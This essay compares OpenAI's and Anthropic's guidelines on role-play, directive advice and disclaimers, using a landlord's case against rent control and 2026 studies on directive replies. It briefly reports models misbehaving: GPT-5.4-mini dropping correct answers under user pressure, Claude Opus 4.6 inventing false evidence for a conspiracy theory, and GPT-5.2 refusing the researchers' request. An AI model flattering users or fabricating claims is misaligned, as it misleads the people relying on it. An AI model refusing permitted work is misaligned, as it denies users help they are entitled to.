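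In the landlord's case, the model can state the 15% fall in supply in San Francisco confidently, because it is a published finding. The claim that a cap in the user's city would also reduce supply is a forecast, so "would probably" is more accurate than "will". The landlord can still be as indignant about property rights as the user likes.

Deciding when to leave the role is harder. OpenAI's instruction to play along suits a user who is enjoying the performance or practising a negotiation. But if the user asks "is that 15% figure real?", a reply in character, such as "I watched it happen", would be useless, because the user now wants to know what is true rather than what a landlord would say. The same applies if the user asks "so should I vote against it?" or if a tenant asks whether they can legally withhold rent. Anthropic treats one such question as especially serious, and says Claude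 should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a character.

Users who ask how to vote may want a verdict, but OpenAI generally wants models not to take a stance on moral questions. It applies a similar principle to some personal decisions. When a user wonders whether a relationship is over, the approved reply is to ask what changed and when. Replying "Honestly? Yes" is a violation because it answers the question for the user. In another example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES". The joke is honest because a user is unlikely to mistake a coin flip for evidence.

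### What models do

The documents describe what the companies want, which can differ from what their models do. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Several 2026 experiments suggest where the gaps are, though none was designed to test either document.

OpenAI asks that a model not change its stance solely to agree with a user. But under pressure from a simulated user, GPT-5.4-mini abandoned far more correct answers by default than it did when Naveed and Fain instructed it to put accuracy first. The model was evidently able to keep more of its correct answers than it did by default.

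Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories tested behaviour closer to that in the landlord's case. When told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 made many false claims. The researchers knew that this was advocacy, but the participants reading the claims hadn't set up any role-play, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of performative assertions. GPT-5.2 tended to argue against the theory instead, which protected participants but also refused the researchers' request.

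In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues measured how often models take over a user's judgment. They classified a reply as oracular, or directive, if it supplied an interpretation, decision or script. Advising someone to do a PhD is directive, even with good evidence, while giving facts about PhD programmes or encouraging the person to reflect is not. GPT-5.5 was more directive than the Claude, Gemini and small open models they compared it with, even when users had asked for options or considerations rather than a verdict.

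Users often ask for directive replies, so a high rate of them doesn't prove that a model is breaking OpenAI's rules. Directive replies are more worrying when the user didn't ask for a verdict. If someone asks which factors might make a manager's criticism fair and the model replies that the manager was unfair, it has made the judgment for them instead of helping them make it.

### Training models to leave the judging to the user

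Cheng and colleagues also tried two ways to make models less directive. The simpler one was to add the user's goal to the prompt. Depending on the version, this goal was to figure the matter out themselves, to get an answer as quickly as possible, or to build lasting understanding.

The researchers tested these prompts on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four small open models. The models consistently gave less directive replies when told that the user wanted to work the matter out, and slightly less directive replies when told that the user wanted lasting understanding. They gave more directive replies when told that the user wanted a fast answer. The main test used only prompts that had originally received directive replies, which left more room for improvement than usual, but the pattern was the same in a random sample of 600 prompts.

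Models were less helpful when they had to work out the goal themselves. Asking them to reason about the user's likely long-term goals did not significantly change how directive they were. When they had to choose one of the three goals before replying, the large commercial models chose "fast answer" 49% to 58% of the time, while the small open models chose it at most 8% of the time. Nobody had asked the users what they wanted, so the experiment can't show which models guessed better. But it shows that a model's assumption about the user can determine whether it gives a verdict.

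The other method was preference training. Cheng and colleagues used a version called direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply in each pair marked as preferred. The model becomes more likely to write replies like the preferred ones and less likely to write replies like the others.

For each of 6,821 prompts, the researchers paired the original directive reply with a less directive one written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and marked the less directive one as preferred. They could train only the four open models because they had no access to the commercial models' internals. Training reduced directive replies about as much as prompting did. Gemini was also the main judge of whether the new replies were directive, which could have made the training look more effective than it was, although two other models and two human annotators mostly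 agreed with its judgments.

The models that became least directive received the lowest scores from a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. The trained models asked more clarifying questions, which people usually find less satisfying than answers.

The researchers showed 198 people ten pairs of replies each. Those who picked the reply they liked better chose the less directive one 46% of the time. Those who imagined wanting to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time.

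Both figures are close to an even split, so neither kind of reply was clearly better for most people. The 53% is especially uncertain because it only just reached statistical significance, in a test that doesn't appear to account for each person having judged ten pairs. Participants were also judging replies to other people's questions, and the experiment didn't measure whether the less directive replies led to better reasoning. Still, a company that trains its models on which reply people immediately prefer will train them to give verdicts, and even a small preference can have a large effect when training repeats it thousands of times.

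### Three replies to the rent-control request

A user has asked for the case against rent control as a landlord would make it. One possible reply is bare advocacy:

> I own twelve flats. If the city holds my rents below what repairs and taxes cost me, I'll sell to people who want to live in them, and other owners will do the same. This happened in San Francisco after the city extended rent control in 1994. The landlords it covered cut their rental housing by 15%, and rents across the city rose by 5.1%. A cap helps tenants who already have a lease, but everyone else has to compete for fewer flats.

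Another gives the same speech and adds a short note with the main objection:

> This is only the landlord's side. The strongest reply comes from the same study, which found that rent control made tenants nearly 20% more likely to stay at their addresses and greatly benefited those it covered.

A model trained to be less directive might ask questions instead:

> Which homes would the cap cover, and could their owners sell or convert them? Who matters more to you, the people renting there now or the people hoping to move in? What would convince you that the cap had failed?

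A debate student with an assigned side should get the speech without an added objection. The student knows the speech is one-sided, and an opponent will argue the other side. An objection would help the student prepare a rebuttal, but the student can ask for it separately.

The speech with the note serves a voter better, because the speech alone gives no indication of the benefits to tenants. The questions would help a voter who already knows the proposal and the evidence. Someone who doesn't know which homes the cap covers can't answer the first question, and would leave the chat with less information than they came for. The second question is worth asking after the model has presented the evidence, because only the voter can answer it.

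A user who has asked for no caveats should also get the speech without them. The speech should still include "in San Francisco" and "the landlords it covered", even though these phrases may look like caveats, because without them a finding about one law in one city becomes a false claim about rent control everywhere. If this user then asks whether a cap would raise rents locally, the model should answer in its own voice and include any real uncertainty.

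A request usually doesn't show which of these people is asking. The speech with the note is the best default because a debate student who doesn't want the note can delete two sentences, but a voter who gets the speech without it may never learn what is missing. The note also stays with the speech if the user copies the whole response into a message. Once a user mentions a debate or asks for no caveats, the model should stop adding the note.

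### Paternalism, empty disclaimers and false neutrality

An adult who asks for an argument may reasonably resent a model that tries to improve their thinking instead. OpenAI takes this objection seriously. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants models to follow applicable instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" and doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey.

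The objection is strong against a model that replaces the landlord's speech with questions. The user asked for a speech and didn't get one, because the developer decided that thinking would be better for them. The objection is much weaker against the note, which leaves the speech intact and which the user can switch off. Leaving out the note isn't neutral either, since someone has to choose the default for users who haven't stated a preference.

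User preferences don't settle how a model should present a viewpoint. When Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people who had donated their chat histories what they gained from using AI for personal matters, 83% chose new perspectives or possibilities and 77% chose a plan for what to do next. A model that only asks questions would fail many of them, and so would one that only gives instructions. Most of these people had also misjudged how they used AI. That is a reason for developers to show people their habits and let them choose a setting, but it doesn't give developers the right to choose for them.

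Disclaimers can also be empty. In March 2026, OpenAI updated its ChatGPT model GPT-5.3 Instant, partly to reduce unnecessary caveats, and Anthropic also considers them a fault. A simple test is whether the disclaimer could appear under any answer. "There are many perspectives on this issue" could, so the reader learns nothing about rent control from it. The note about San Francisco's tenants fits only an argument like the landlord's, and it gives the reader a specific finding to weigh and check.

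A model that avoids taking sides can also be unhelpful if it treats a question as open when the evidence has largely answered it. OpenAI warns against "false neutrality" and wants models to give positions attention in proportion to their acceptance and support. But its own examples don't always do this. When a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the approved reply lists possible benefits and harms, such as more revenue and less investment, but doesn't indicate how large or likely any of them are, so the user can't tell which arguments are strong.

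In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the first Model Spec, one contributor suggested that a model should separate factual claims from value judgments and, where values conflict, give advice in the form "if X is what you value then do Y". Asked about rent control, the model could state the research findings plainly, then tell the user that a cap looks better if they put current tenants' security first and worse if they put newcomers' access to housing first.

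This is more useful than a list of perspectives, and the user still has to decide whose interests count for more. It isn't perfectly neutral, because the model chooses which values to mention. A user who cares most about the city's tax revenue, or about keeping a mixed neighbourhood, would have to bring that up. The same discussion includes an objection to having models reassure users that they can believe what they wish, on the grounds that if information changes someone's mind, "that is a feature". The objection is right about the facts on rent control. A model that softens them to avoid influencing anyone leaves the user with a worse basis for deciding.
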